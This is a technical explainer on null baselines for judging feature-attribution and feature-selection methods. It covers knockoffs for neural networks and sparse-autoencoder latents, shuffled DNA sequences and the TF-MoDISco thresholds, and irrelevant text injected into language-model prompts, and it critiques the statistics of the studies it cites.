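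In the extreme case, the hospital stores the same kidney value in two columns. Each knockoff then has to equal the real value, both differences are zero, and the method never selects the kidney value, even if it is the best predictor in the table. This fits the definition because each column is conditionally null, but it isn't what the hospital wants. One remedy is to test groups of similar features together. *Deep-gKnock* does this with a neural network and controls the FDR for groups, so the hospital could learn that its kidney tests matter but not which of them does.

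Large tables often contain nearly redundant combinations of columns. A single $s$ for all features then has to be tiny, and the method selects very few features. Candès and colleagues therefore prefer a separate $s_j$ for each feature, chosen to minimize the total correlation between features and their knockoffs. This calculation is too slow for very large tables, so they approximate it by dividing the features into blocks.

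The Gaussian formula also assumes that the features are normally distributed and that $\Sigma$ is known. The exact method for other distributions draws the knockoffs one at a time, each from the distribution of its feature given the other features and the knockoffs already drawn. Candès and colleagues consider this complicated in practice and use knockoffs that match only the means and correlations.

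Generative networks can try to match the whole distribution. In *Deep Knockoffs* (2018), a network takes a row of real values and some random numbers and outputs a row of knockoffs. It is trained to minimize the maximum mean discrepancy between the table's distributions before and after a swap. This discrepancy measures how different two distributions are and can be estimated directly from samples. It replaces the second network that an earlier type of generative model needs to learn to tell the two distributions apart.

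Using an estimated distribution weakens the guarantee, however good the generator is. If irrelevant features beat their knockoffs 60% of the time, they produce three positive values for every two negative ones. The method uses the number of negative values to estimate the number of false positives, so its estimate is too low, and the true error rate could be around 15% at a target of 10%. Candès and colleagues report that their method was robust to estimated distributions in preliminary experiments, but the hospital has no simple way to check whether this holds for its own data.

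### DeepPINK

The obvious way to use knockoffs with a neural network is to double its inputs, but this turns out to work badly. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, found that such a network often missed most or all of the relevant features. They therefore added a first layer in which each feature meets only its own knockoff. Unit $j$ of this layer computes

$$z_j x_j + \tilde{z}_j \tilde{x}_j,$$

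and passes the result to an ordinary network with two hidden layers. The weights $z_j$ and $\tilde z_j$ start out equal and compete during training. To measure how much the rest of the network relies on unit $j$, Lu and colleagues multiply the weight matrices of the later layers into a single number $w_j$ for each unit. The difference is then

$$W_j = (z_j w_j)^2 - (\tilde{z}_j w_j)^2.$$

DeepPINK was tested on 1,000 examples with 50 to 3,000 normally distributed features and a target false discovery rate of 20%. In the linear setting, the response was a weighted sum of 30 features plus noise. In the nonlinear setting, it was half the cube of a weighted sum of ten features, plus noise. The table shows results for some of the feature counts, averaged over 20 repetitions.

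| Setting | Features | DeepPINK: false discoveries | DeepPINK: relevant features found | Plain network: false discoveries | Plain network: relevant features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 | 4.6% | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| Linear | 400 | 2.2% | 97% | 29% | 95% |
| Linear | 1,000 | 2.3% | 97% | 0.7% | 40% |
| Cubic | 50 | 13% | 98% | 17% | 89% |
| Cubic | 200 | 4.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
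| Cubic | 3,000 | 5.1% | 100% | 4.6% | 31% |

Across all sizes, DeepPINK's error rate stayed between 0.7% and 13%, and it found at least 95% of the relevant features. With 200 features, the plain network's error rate was 0% only because it found no features. Lu and colleagues write that the plain network also kept to the target, but its error rate was 29% in one setting and 21% in another. These high rates could be due to chance, since there were only 20 repetitions, or to estimating the correlations from the data.

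They also used DeepLIFT, an attribution method related to Integrated Gradients, to score features in the plain network. In the linear setting, selecting features by these scores identified every relevant feature when there were 50 features in total, but only 12% of the relevant ones when there were 1,000. Knockoffs can thus supply a threshold for ordinary attribution scores, but the threshold may be too strict to be useful unless the network is designed to compare features with their knockoffs.

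DeepPINK's own score has a blind spot that these simulations could not reveal. The number $w_j$ treats the network as if it had no nonlinear steps. Suppose the predicted risk is lowest at a potassium level of 4 and rises equally on both sides:

$$|x - 4| = \max(0,\, x - 4) + \max(0,\, 4 - x).$$

The weights along the two routes, +1 and −1, cancel, so $w_j$ is zero and DeepPINK would miss potassium. A weighted sum and its cube each only rise or only fall as one feature increases, so neither setting contains such a case. This cancellation makes DeepPINK miss features but does not add false discoveries.

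On real data, Lu and colleagues looked for mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs and compared the results with a list of mutations associated with treatment. For one drug, DeepPINK selected 18 mutations, all of them on the list. But the features record whether each mutation is present or absent, so they are far from normally distributed and the formal guarantee doesn't apply. In another data set, with only 98 people and 301 nutrients and gut bacteria, DeepPINK selected eight nutrients and eight bacteria as related to body mass index. Lu and colleagues cite published evidence for each one, but this is weak support because nobody knows how many of the other 285 also have a published link to body weight.

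### Newer networks and their guarantees

*DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) generates knockoffs with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. It keeps the paired first layer but adds a second score, based on the average absolute gradient of the prediction error. This score would not miss potassium, because the absolute values keep the two sides from cancelling. The simulations use 1,000 examples of 50 genes, five of them relevant, with eight kinds of relationship and a target error rate of 20%. Ge and Lu report more power than knockoffs from autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct data) and an error rate that stayed at the target. At 20%, the method has to select at least five genes or none, so with only five relevant genes the test is all-or-nothing.

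A more serious problem is that the published algorithm starts each knockoff from pure noise and never uses the real row that the knockoff is supposed to accompany. Even a perfect diffusion model would then produce the values of an unrelated patient. The knockoff of $x_2$ would have the right correlation with the knockoff of $x_1$ but none with $x_1$, so the swap condition fails. In the ridge example, the weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would be 0.725 and 0.225 and both knockoffs would get zero, as with shuffled copies. A final step in *DiffKnock* adjusts each column's distribution but does not restore the link between each knockoff and its real row. Ge and Lu refer to proofs in a supplement, but with knockoffs made this way, only the simulations support the claimed error rate.

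*Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) scores a feature by how large a penalty is needed for training to set its weights to zero. One of the paper's three methods uses only the first layer, and another uses all layers. The third trains the network many times and selects features by vote, which should make the selection more stable.

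However, if the vote keeps every feature that at least half the runs selected, the final list can contain up to twice as many false positives on average as a single run. No equally simple bound exists for the proportion of false positives in the list. Liao and colleagues also build their knockoffs with the 2015 method for linear models, whose guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

The newest version, *SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026), pretrains a network once on synthetic tables in which the relevant columns are known, instead of training one on the user's data. For a new table, a single pass gives each column a probability of being relevant, and $W_j$ is the difference between a feature's probability and its knockoff's. The network treats columns the same way whatever their order, and Luo mixes real and knockoff columns at random, so swapping two columns swaps their probabilities. The FDR guarantee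 therefore holds even if the pretraining was poor, provided the knockoffs are valid.

Poor pretraining instead reduces power. A feature can matter only in combination with another, like the two coins that jointly determine a target. When Luo added examples of such features to the synthetic pretraining data, the network's detection rate for them rose from 6% to 36%, and a larger network reached 52%. Without knockoffs, an analysis takes about 0.04 seconds per data set, so repeating it with many knockoff draws should take little time.

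### Decoys for a single prediction

All of these methods select features for a whole data set. They give no guarantee to a doctor who wants to know why the network flagged one scan, because the coin-toss argument applies to columns of data and a single scan has only one value in each column.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *DANCE*, borrow the idea of swapping for single inputs. They look for decoys, which are altered versions of an image that the network can't distinguish from the original beyond a chosen layer. If $F_\ell(x)$ is the network's internal representation of the image $x$ at layer $\ell$, a decoy $\tilde x$ has to satisfy

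$$F_\ell(\tilde{x}) \approx F_\ell(x).$$

The program creates decoys by changing small patches of the image, once to make the pixels as bright as possible and once to make them as dark as possible, while keeping the representation within a small tolerance of the original. It then computes an attribution map for each decoy. A pixel's new score is the difference between its highest and lowest scores across the decoys.

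Lu and colleagues tested this on photographs with patches of 3 by 3 pixels and three attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. They kept the top 20% of pixels, blanked out the rest, and measured how strongly the network still predicted the original class. The decoy scores did better than the original maps and better than versions that replaced the decoys with random noise or a constant colour, or that averaged the maps instead of taking the range. The results were similar for film reviews and for records of network intrusions. When they altered images slightly to distort the explanations, the decoy scores changed less than the original maps.

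None of this gives a null baseline. The condition concerns the representation of one image, not the joint distribution of features and knockoffs, and no pixel's score is compared with a decoy pixel's. The top-20% cut-off is a convention, and Lu and colleagues mention controlling the FDR only as future work.

A low decoy score doesn't show that a pixel is irrelevant. In a linear model such as $f = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2$, the gradient is the same for every decoy, so both inputs score zero when gradients are the attribution method. Lu and colleagues say they designed decoy scores for nonlinear models, but a nonlinear network can still be nearly linear in some inputs.

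### Knockoffs inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a language model's internal activity into many units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent represents one recognisable concept. With tens of thousands of latents, many will correlate with any given label by chance.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, November 2025) applied knockoffs to this problem. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through Pythia-70M, a small language model, and recorded 32,768 latents from one layer. He kept the 512 with the highest average activity and made Gaussian knockoffs from their estimated correlations. He then used all 1,024 columns, the latents and their knockoffs, to predict whether each review was positive, using logistic regression with a penalty on absolute weights. With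 the difference in absolute weights as $W_j$ and a target rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents.

The formal guarantee doesn't carry over to this experiment. Many latents are inactive most of the time, and one of the ten highest-ranked was active in only 5.2% of the sentences. A Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero, so anyone could tell the real column from the knockoff, and the swap condition fails. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract that the Gaussian distribution is a stand-in, but elsewhere in the paper he claims a guarantee that doesn't require normality. The error could go in either direction. He did not test the method on data with known answers or repeat it with a second random seed.

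He concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% claim does not follow, because a relevant latent can miss the threshold through low power. His own figures suggest that more than 25% are relevant, even if the knockoffs were valid. Of the 512 differences, 332 were positive and 180 were not. Irrelevant latents should have positive differences about as often as negative ones, so at most about 360 latents would be irrelevant and at least about 150 would be relevant.

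Enkhbayar also reports that the selected latents' differences averaged 5.4 times the absolute differences of the rest. Part of that gap comes from the selection itself, since the top 129 of 512 draws from a normal distribution would show a ratio of about 2. He interprets strongly negative differences as a sign of misleading latents, but irrelevant latents should have negative differences half the time, and the method relies on these negative values to estimate its errors.

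Even with perfect knockoffs, the result would concern the link between latents and the review labels. The regression doesn't measure how Pythia uses a latent, so a selected latent could carry information about sentiment that Pythia doesn't use.

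## Shuffled DNA sequences as null inputs

Shadow features and knockoffs only help if a model trains on them. With DNA, a researcher can instead give null inputs to an already trained network.

DNA is a sequence built from four bases, written A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors turn genes up or down by binding to short patterns in the sequence, called motifs. A network might read 1,000 bases and predict whether a particular transcription factor binds there. An attribution method then scores each base to help the user find which short stretches the network responded to.

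To get null scores, the user shuffles the sequence, runs it through the same network and computes attribution scores in the same way. The shuffled sequence fills the same 1,000 positions as the original, so it passes through the same weights, including the accidental ones. Its scores measure how much attribution stretches receive when they can contain a motif only by chance.

### Why the shuffle keeps neighbouring pairs

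A plain shuffle keeps the number of each base but not the order. The usual method, dinucleotide shuffling, also keeps the number of each pair of neighbouring bases. For example, the sequence ACAGAT contains the pairs AC, CA, AG, GA and AT. Its six letters have 120 different arrangements, but only ACAGAT and AGACAT have exactly those pairs.

A program can find such arrangements of a long sequence by drawing an arrow from each base to the next. The original sequence is then a walk that uses every arrow once, and any other walk that uses every arrow once is a valid shuffle. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (Han and Kim, 2026) traces this method to a 1985 paper by Altschul and Erickson.

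Plain shuffling makes null scores too low because it breaks up pairs of adjacent bases. Suppose the network gives a small positive score to every CA pair because such pairs are slightly more common where the factor binds. A 20-base stretch that repeats CA has ten of these pairs, and a plain shuffle leaves five on average. The real stretch would therefore score about twice as high as its null, although it contains no motif. Plain shuffling also creates many CG pairs, which are rare in most human DNA, so the network receives input unlike its training data.

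In *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*, Rockenbach, Zanini and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of control matters. They trained a network to predict gene expression in oilseed rape and a related plant, inserted motifs at different positions around genes, and measured the change in the prediction. Motifs for one family of transcription factors, AP2/EREBP, seemed to raise expression just after the start of a gene when the control was a random sequence of the same length. The pattern was much weaker when the control was a scrambled copy of the motif, which has the same letters in a different order. Reversed and scrambled copies had 42% to 119% of the effect of the intact motif, so the network was probably responding mostly to the motif's many Gs and Cs. For another family, TCP, such copies had only 8% to 23% of the effect. The study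 measured changes in the output, not attribution scores, but an attribution null that doesn't preserve composition has the same weakness.

Dinucleotide shuffling destroys longer repeats, which are common in real DNA, and sometimes creates a motif by accident. If all bases are equally common, a particular six-base pattern appears by chance in about one in five shuffled sequences of 1,000 bases, while a particular ten-base pattern appears in only about one in 1,000. These accidental motifs raise the null scores and make the threshold stricter.

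Shuffled sequences can also make the threshold too low, which is harder to detect than making it too high. A network may have accidental weights that affect the output only when a motif is present. Shuffled sequences rarely contain the motif, so their scores would understate the noise in real sequences.

### Shuffled sequences as reference inputs

Papers on DNA networks often also use shuffled sequences as reference inputs for attribution methods. Rockenbach and colleagues, for example, made ten dinucleotide-shuffled copies of each gene's sequence and used them as references for a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over several references.

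Getting null scores requires explaining a shuffled copy as if it were a real gene, using further shuffled copies as its references. Its scores would not all be zero. If the network's output were 0.30 for the shuffled copy and 0.25 on average for its references, completeness would require the scores to add up to about 0.05, and individual bases could have much larger positive and negative scores that mostly cancel.

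### How TF-MoDISco sets its threshold

TF-MoDISco collects high-scoring stretches, called seqlets, from many sequences and groups similar ones into motifs. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes how the method sets the score threshold for seqlets.

The program first sums the attribution scores in a sliding window, typically about 20 bases wide, that moves one base at a time. A sequence of 1,000 bases has 981 windows of 20 bases. Summing makes motifs easier to distinguish from noise. Suppose each of ten motif bases scores 1 and the noise at each base is independent, with a standard deviation of 1. A single motif base is then hard to distinguish from noise, but the sum over a window containing the whole motif is 10 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 4.5.

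It then needs window sums from noise. If the user supplies attribution scores for dinucleotide-shuffled sequences, the program computes the same sums on them. Otherwise it estimates the noise from the real scores, assuming that most small sums are noise and that noise follows a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of its peak. After moving the peak to zero, it considers the positive sums. If a share $q$ of them lies below the value $x_q$, the exponential curve through that point has the rate

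$$\lambda_q = \frac{-\ln(1-q)}{x_q}.$$

The program computes this rate at every fifth percentile from the 5th to the 95th and keeps the highest, which gives the steepest curve. If half the positive sums are below 0.2 and 95% are below 2, the rates at those two points are about 3.5 and 1.5. At a rate of 3.5, only 0.1% of noise sums would exceed 2, but 5% of the real sums do, so nearly all of those look like signal. The program does the same for the negative sums, then draws random values from the two curves to use as null sums.

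The fitted curve can mislead because noise need not fall off exponentially. If a network occasionally gives large scores to meaningless stretches, the fit treats those scores as signal, whereas shuffled sequences might show that they are noise. Kundaje Lab's *Releases*, the release notes from the Stanford group that develops the program, also warn that the Laplace distribution may fit badly.

Next, the program pools real and null windows, giving both groups the same total weight, and uses isotonic regression to estimate how the share of null windows falls as the score rises. The threshold is the lowest score at which this share is no higher than the error rate the user chose. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 windows of each kind.

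| Window sum | Real windows | Null windows | Share of null windows in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 700 | 960 | 58% |
| 1 to 2 | 50 | 30 | 38% |
| 2 to 3 | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Above 3 | 200 | 0 | 0% |

At an error rate of 20%, the threshold is 2. Earlier versions of the program instead compared the total numbers of null and real windows above a threshold. They would have accepted a threshold of 1, because 40 null windows against 300 real ones is only 13%. But about 30 of the 50 real windows between 1 and 2 could be noise, which is hard to see in a total that includes the strong windows above 3. According to Kundaje Lab, the developers switched to isotonic regression for this reason.

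The false discovery rate can exceed the chosen rate. The calculation depends on the quality of the null sums. Also, when null windows make up 20% of the pooled windows, there is one null window for every four real ones, so up to a quarter of the real windows near the threshold may be noise.

There is also no agreed error rate. The developers raised the default from 0.05 to 0.2 because 0.05 tended to miss weakly binding motifs even when the null fitted well. The paper on BPNet, a network that predicts protein binding, used 0.01, and the program's own example used 0.15, which led one user to ask the developers how to choose.

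### When there is no signal

If the real sequences contain nothing that the network responds to, real and null sums have the same distribution. The share of null windows then stays near 50% at every score, and hardly any windows should pass. But by default, if fewer than 3% or more than 20% of windows pass, TF-MoDISco drops the calculated threshold and ranks all windows by absolute score. It then sets a new threshold that lets through exactly 3% or 20%.

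With 1,000 sequences of 1,000 bases each, about 29,000 windows therefore pass even if every score is noise. The null doesn't affect this number, because the rule is in effect a top-3% cut-off instead of a test against noise.

The 3% minimum is sensible if the sequences contain motifs. A ten-base motif fits into 11 different 20-base windows, so 3% of the 981 windows in a sequence is enough for two or three motifs. Researchers usually choose sequences that they know proteins bind to, so this is a modest assumption, but it is a bad one for a network that has learned nothing. The 20% maximum can also remove real signal from short sequences. If 200-base sequences each contain four separate motifs, about 44 of the 181 windows in each sequence hold a complete motif, but only 36 can pass.

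tangermeme's *Tutorial A4*, part of the documentation for a software library for DNA models, shows the effect of the minimum. The tutorial inserts three motifs into a random sequence of 2,000 bases and applies TF-MoDISco's rule to the attribution scores. It returns 19 seqlets. The top three have total scores of 0.79, 0.69 and 0.62 and match the inserted motifs, while the fourth scores only 0.15. The tutorial treats the other 16 as likely false positives and explains them by the required minimum.

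This does little harm within TF-MoDISco, because later steps group the seqlets and filter them more strictly. But anyone who uses the list of seqlets as the final result needs to add another filter or set the minimum to zero so that the program can return no seqlets.

### What current versions do

The developers have since rewritten the program as tfmodisco-lite. In May 2026, the newest release on piwheels' *modisco-lite* page was version 2.4.0, from June 2025. The command in its instructions takes the sequences and their attribution scores but no scores from shuffled sequences. Among other software built on the method, a script hosted by Stanford University (2025) passes no null scores to the program, and neither CREsted, a package for DNA models, nor tangermeme's *seqlet* documentation lists an option for them.

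When it has only real scores, the software has to estimate the noise from the same data it tests. According to its instructions, tfmodisco-lite is an exact reimplementation apart from one minor fix, so it presumably uses the fitted Laplace curve. The Stanford script and CREsted set the error rate to 0.05, while tangermeme's default is 0.2. Tangermeme still uses the limits of 3% and 20% by default.

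A user can still build a null baseline manually by computing attribution scores for shuffled sequences, running the whole program on them and counting the motifs it reports. Because of the 3% rule, the program will start with many noise seqlets, so this run tests whether the later steps remove them.

The tangermeme library also has its own method, which gives p-values to stretches of 4 to 25 bases. It keeps a stretch only if every shorter stretch inside it, down to four bases, also has a p-value below the threshold. But the method calculates each p-value by comparing the stretch with others in the same data, so about 1% of the four-base stretches will have a p-value below 0.01 whether or not there is any signal.

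In the tutorial, this method found all three motifs and returned only two other stretches. But the smallest p-value, about $5 \times 10^{-15}$, went to a stretch with a total score of −0.024, while a motif with a total of 0.446 got 0.005. The tutorial attributes this to the small number of negative stretches available for comparison. A later version of tangermeme changed the calculation to make the p-values more faithful. TF-MINDI's developers renamed the "p-value" column in their related program "score" because some of its methods don't produce p-values, according to its *Changelog*.

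### Chance levels for finding a known motif

Biologists know the motif for many transcription factors, so researchers can test an attribution method by checking whether the highest-scoring stretch of DNA overlaps the motif. Han and Kim point out, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that such overlaps also need a null value, because a stretch chosen at random sometimes overlaps the motif too.

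They take the stretch with the highest total attribution that is as long as the motif, and measure what share of the motif it covers. This share is called recovery. For a motif of $L$ bases in a sequence of $N$ bases, a random stretch can start at $N-L+1$ positions. One of them covers all $L$ bases, two cover $L-1$, two cover $L-2$, and so on down to one base. These overlaps add up to $L^2$ bases, provided the motif is not too close to an edge. Dividing by the number of positions gives the average overlap, and dividing by $L$ turns it into a share:

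$$\pi_0 = \frac{L}{N-L+1}.$$

The factor CTCF has a 19-base motif, so its chance level in a 512-base sequence is $19/494 \approx 0.0385$. Across 268 factors, motif lengths range from 6 to 21 bases and chance levels from 0.0118 to 0.0427. A recovery of 0.04 is therefore more than three times the chance level for the shortest motifs and slightly below it for the longest.

The formula assumes that motifs can be anywhere, but researchers usually centre the sequences on binding sites. An attribution method that always favoured the middle would do better than $\pi_0$ without responding to the bases at all. Han and Kim therefore also estimate a chance level $\pi$ from the actual positions of the motifs, which is 1.6 to 2 times as high, and use it to correct the recovery $s$:

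$$\frac{s - \pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

The result is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect recovery. The table shows it for five factors, with attributions from Integrated Gradients.

| Factor | Motif length | Chance level, any position | Chance level, actual positions | Recovery | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 19 | 0.0385 | 0.0697 | 0.586 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 11 | 0.0219 | 0.0443 | 0.502 | 0.479 |
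| MAX | 10 | 0.0199 | 0.0364 | 0.339 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 15 | 0.0301 | 0.0531 | 0.013 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 15 | 0.0301 | 0.0478 | 0.009 | −0.041 |

Han and Kim give conflicting accounts of where the recovery figures come from. In the results section, they say they measured the figures on their own models, DNA language models fine-tuned separately for each factor. In the limitations section, they say they read the figures off a plot in an earlier study. They also attribute the same figures to their own models in the caption of a second table, so the first account is more likely, but the preprint is not conclusive.

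The earlier study by Zhou, Huang and Li put the five factors into three classes: CTCF and MAX with good recovery, GATA1 with degraded recovery, and SP1 and TBP with almost none. Han and Kim write that this classification no longer holds after correcting for chance, since GATA1 now ranks above MAX. But GATA1 already ranks above MAX in the uncorrected column, and the correction only swaps TBP and SP1, which are practically tied.

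The correction also explains little in the earlier study's own data. Han and Kim divided values from the study's plot by the chance levels for any position and got ratios of 15.3 for CTCF, 15.4 for MAX and 13.3 for GATA1. Multiplying the ratios by those chance levels gives raw recoveries of about 0.59, 0.31 and 0.29, so GATA1 was already close to MAX. The correction matters more for SP1 and TBP, where the ratios were 1.4 and 1.5. Their raw recoveries of about 0.04 could look like weak success, but they are below chance when the calculation accounts for the motifs' central position.

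The order of GATA1 and MAX is uncertain in any case. When Han and Kim repeated the fine-tuning five times for GATA1, its corrected score ranged from 0.271 to 0.491, although the models classified sequences about equally well. Three runs for MAX gave scores from 0.276 to 0.326. The gap between these two factors and the lowest-scoring pair, SP1 and TBP, is much more reliable, since no run for either of those scored above 0.01.

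### Networks that respond to null inputs

Low recovery for SP1 and TBP could mean that the attribution method missed the motif or that the network never used it. To find out which, Han and Kim ran other inputs through their models. The table shows the average output, the predicted probability that the factor binds.

| Factor | Real binding sites | Random sequences | Fully masked input |
|---|---|---|---|
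| CTCF | 0.797 | 0.303 | 0.596 |
| GATA1 | 0.950 | 0.718 | 0.060 |
| MAX | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.032 |
| TBP | 0.745 | 0.983 | 0.187 |
| SP1 | 0.917 | 0.946 | 0.200 |

The TBP and SP1 networks scored random sequences higher than real binding sites. Dinucleotide-shuffled binding sites also scored well above ordinary DNA without a site, by 0.24 for CTCF and by as much as 0.72 for TBP. Simple models that only counted short subsequences performed nearly as well as the full networks on TBP and SP1, but not on CTCF. The TBP and SP1 networks could therefore do most of their task without the motif, so an attribution method that gives the motif a low score may be accurate.

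The results for MAX complicate this explanation. Its network also gave random sequences nearly the same output as real sites, yet its attributions found the motif far more often than expected by chance. A network can use a motif and still respond strongly to sequences without it, particularly random sequences unlike its training data.

Shuffling removes the motif but keeps the composition, which the TBP network relies on heavily. Attribution scores on shuffled TBP sites could therefore be so large that few stretches of the real sites exceed them. That would be the right result for testing whether the network responds to the motif, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network responds to nothing in these sequences.

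Masking, which replaces every base with the letter N for "unknown", is not a neutral alternative. The CTCF network gave a fully masked sequence a binding probability of 0.596, above its decision boundary. When Han and Kim masked the highest-scoring positions step by step, the network's output fell from 0.676 to 0.555 after 32 positions, then rose to 0.767 after 128. Researchers can check for this problem by running the fully masked sequence through the network once before computing attribution scores.

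## Irrelevant words in the input of a language model

Text has no null input as convenient as a shuffled DNA sequence, which still resembles DNA. Shuffled words no longer form sentences, and the model has rarely seen anything like them. Researchers therefore usually keep the prompt intact, add words irrelevant to the task, and look at the attribution scores those words get.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, each with a position. In most current models, the internal representation of a token depends on all the tokens before it, so inserting an irrelevant sentence at the start of a prompt changes the representation of everything that follows. Attribution methods that remove words have the same problem, because removing a word changes the representation of the words after it.

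*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) found that realigning a question's text can greatly change the measured effect of added information on a model's uncertainty. The paper studies classifiers, built from language models, that give each answer to a multiple-choice question a lower and an upper probability. The gap between the two measures uncertainty, and the paper's method attributes this gap to the question's tokens. In one synthetic medical question, adding a test result narrowed the gap by 0.479 when the model read both versions normally. But the attribution method, a relative of Integrated Gradients, needs two inputs of equal length, so the researchers moved the shared text of the shorter version to the positions it had in the longer one. Compared with this realigned version, the version with the test result had a gap 0.003 wider. Across four such pairs, realignment changed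 the measured effect by 0.20 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 1. Positions may not explain all of this change, because realigning the text could also drop or repeat tokens.

### Tokens without content

Some tokens carry no content but strongly affect the output. The classifiers in *XU-RS* normally read their prediction from the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the label "Answer:". That label contains no medical information, but everything the model has computed about the question has to pass through it to affect the prediction. *Explaining Large Language Models Decisions Using Shapley Values* (2024) uses the term "token noise" for when words with little information disproportionately influence a model's decision. A high score for such a word correctly describes the model, so the word can't serve as a null.

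Researchers often leave irrelevant tokens out. Achara and colleagues rank only tokens that contain a letter or digit and belong to the question or its answer options. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares the words that influence a model's answer with those that influence its explanation of that answer, and excludes punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise.

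Excluding tokens shortens the list but does not set a threshold for the rest. The model still uses the excluded tokens, so the remaining scores may no longer add up to the change in output. Punctuation can also matter to the task. In a doctor's note, "No pain" and "No, pain" mean opposite things, and an explanation without commas could not show why the model treated them differently.

### Injecting noise into prompts

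In *TokenSHAP*, Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) inserted random words at random places in prompts from a public collection of instructions. Their method removes different combinations of tokens and measures how similar the model's response to each shortened prompt is to its response to the full prompt. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent.

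Horovicz and Goldshmidt's method scored real words 0.033 higher on average than injected ones. The difference was 0.019 when a language model guessed the importance of each word, and 0.017 when the scores were random numbers. Random scores should show no difference on average, so a gap of about 0.017 can arise from chance or from the way the scores were pooled. Horovicz and Goldshmidt call their result a significant improvement, but it is only about twice that gap. They also don't report checking whether the injected words changed the response, and any that did would deserve a high score.

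*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) added such a check. Its method, FeatureSHAP, extends TokenSHAP by scoring larger pieces of the prompt, such as a requirement or a code statement, instead of single tokens. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

The experiments covered two tasks, writing Python code from a description and summarising Python code in words, with three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder and with GPT-4.1-nano. In the first test, the noise was one of 20 nonsense sentences, such as "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive". In the second, it was a piece of another prompt from the same benchmark, such as an instruction to implement binary search in a prompt about text processing. The noise had about as many tokens as the other pieces and was inserted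 at a random position.

Vitale and colleagues then kept only the prompts for which the model's output stayed the same, character for character. They also dropped prompts with more than 12 pieces, because exact Shapley values would take too long to compute. The Noise Score is the score that FeatureSHAP gives to the injected piece, and it should be close to zero. For comparison, they gave every piece a random number and divided each number by the total.

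| Task and model | Prompts kept | Mean Noise Score, nonsense | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, Qwen 3B | 245 | 0.011 | 0.168 |
| Writing code, Qwen 7B | 395 | 0.021 | 0.161 |
| Writing code, Qwen 32B | 341 | 0.010 | 0.167 |
| Writing code, GPT-4.1-nano | 127 | 0.029 | 0.180 |
| Summarising, Qwen 3B | 159 | 0.049 | 0.173 |
| Summarising, Qwen 7B | 284 | 0.021 | 0.194 |
| Summarising, Qwen 32B | 203 | 0.017 | 0.194 |
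| Summarising, GPT-4.1-nano | 217 | 0.034 | 0.181 |

The median Noise Score was zero in every row, and all differences from the random scores were statistically significant. But random scores are a weak baseline. With $n$ pieces, each gets $1/n$ on average, so a value of 0.17 only reflects that a typical prompt had about six pieces.

The second test included a stronger competitor, GPT-5-mini, which read the prompt and the output and estimated the importance of each piece without running the model on altered prompts.

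| Task and model | Prompts kept | Mean Noise Score, borrowed text | GPT-5-mini | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, Qwen 3B | 114 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| Writing code, Qwen 7B | 210 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| Writing code, Qwen 32B | 145 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| Writing code, GPT-4.1-nano | 54 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.163 |
| Summarising, Qwen 3B | 119 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.163 |
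| Summarising, Qwen 7B | 186 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.180 |
| Summarising, Qwen 32B | 143 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.166 |
| Summarising, GPT-4.1-nano | 148 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.190 |

GPT-5-mini had the lower mean in three of the eight rows, but FeatureSHAP gave a score of zero more often. Vitale and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini can recognise the foreign text from its content. A method can therefore do well on this test without measuring anything about the model it is meant to explain.

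The benchmarks contain 1,140 code-writing tasks and 846 summarising tasks. Between 11% and 35% of the prompts stayed in the test with nonsense sentences, and between 5% and 22% with borrowed text. The limit of 12 pieces removed only about 13% and 6%, so in most cases an irrelevant sentence changed the output, at least in its wording. The test therefore covers the prompts on which the model was least sensitive to noise.

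### An unchanged output is not enough

The filter compares the full prompt with and without the noise. The Shapley value also depends on what the noise does when other parts of the prompt are missing. Suppose a prompt consists of a task description and a noise sentence, and $v$ is the similarity of the output to the original one:

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\text{task}) = 1, \quad v(\text{noise}) = 0.2, \quad v(\text{both}) = 1.$$

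The noise passes the filter, because adding it to the task changes nothing. On its own, it still gets a similarity of 0.2, perhaps because the model responds to the zebras with some Python code that shares its opening lines with the original. The Shapley value of the noise is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.1,$$

and the task gets 0.9. The score of 0.1 is the correct Shapley value, even though the Noise Score counts it as an error.

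In a prompt with more pieces, there are more ways for a piece to pass the filter without being functionally null. If a prompt has six pieces including the noise, there are 32 combinations of the other five, and a functionally null piece would have to make no difference to any of them. The filter checks only one combination, which has a weight of 1/6 in the Shapley value, so five-sixths of the weight is on combinations that the filter doesn't check.

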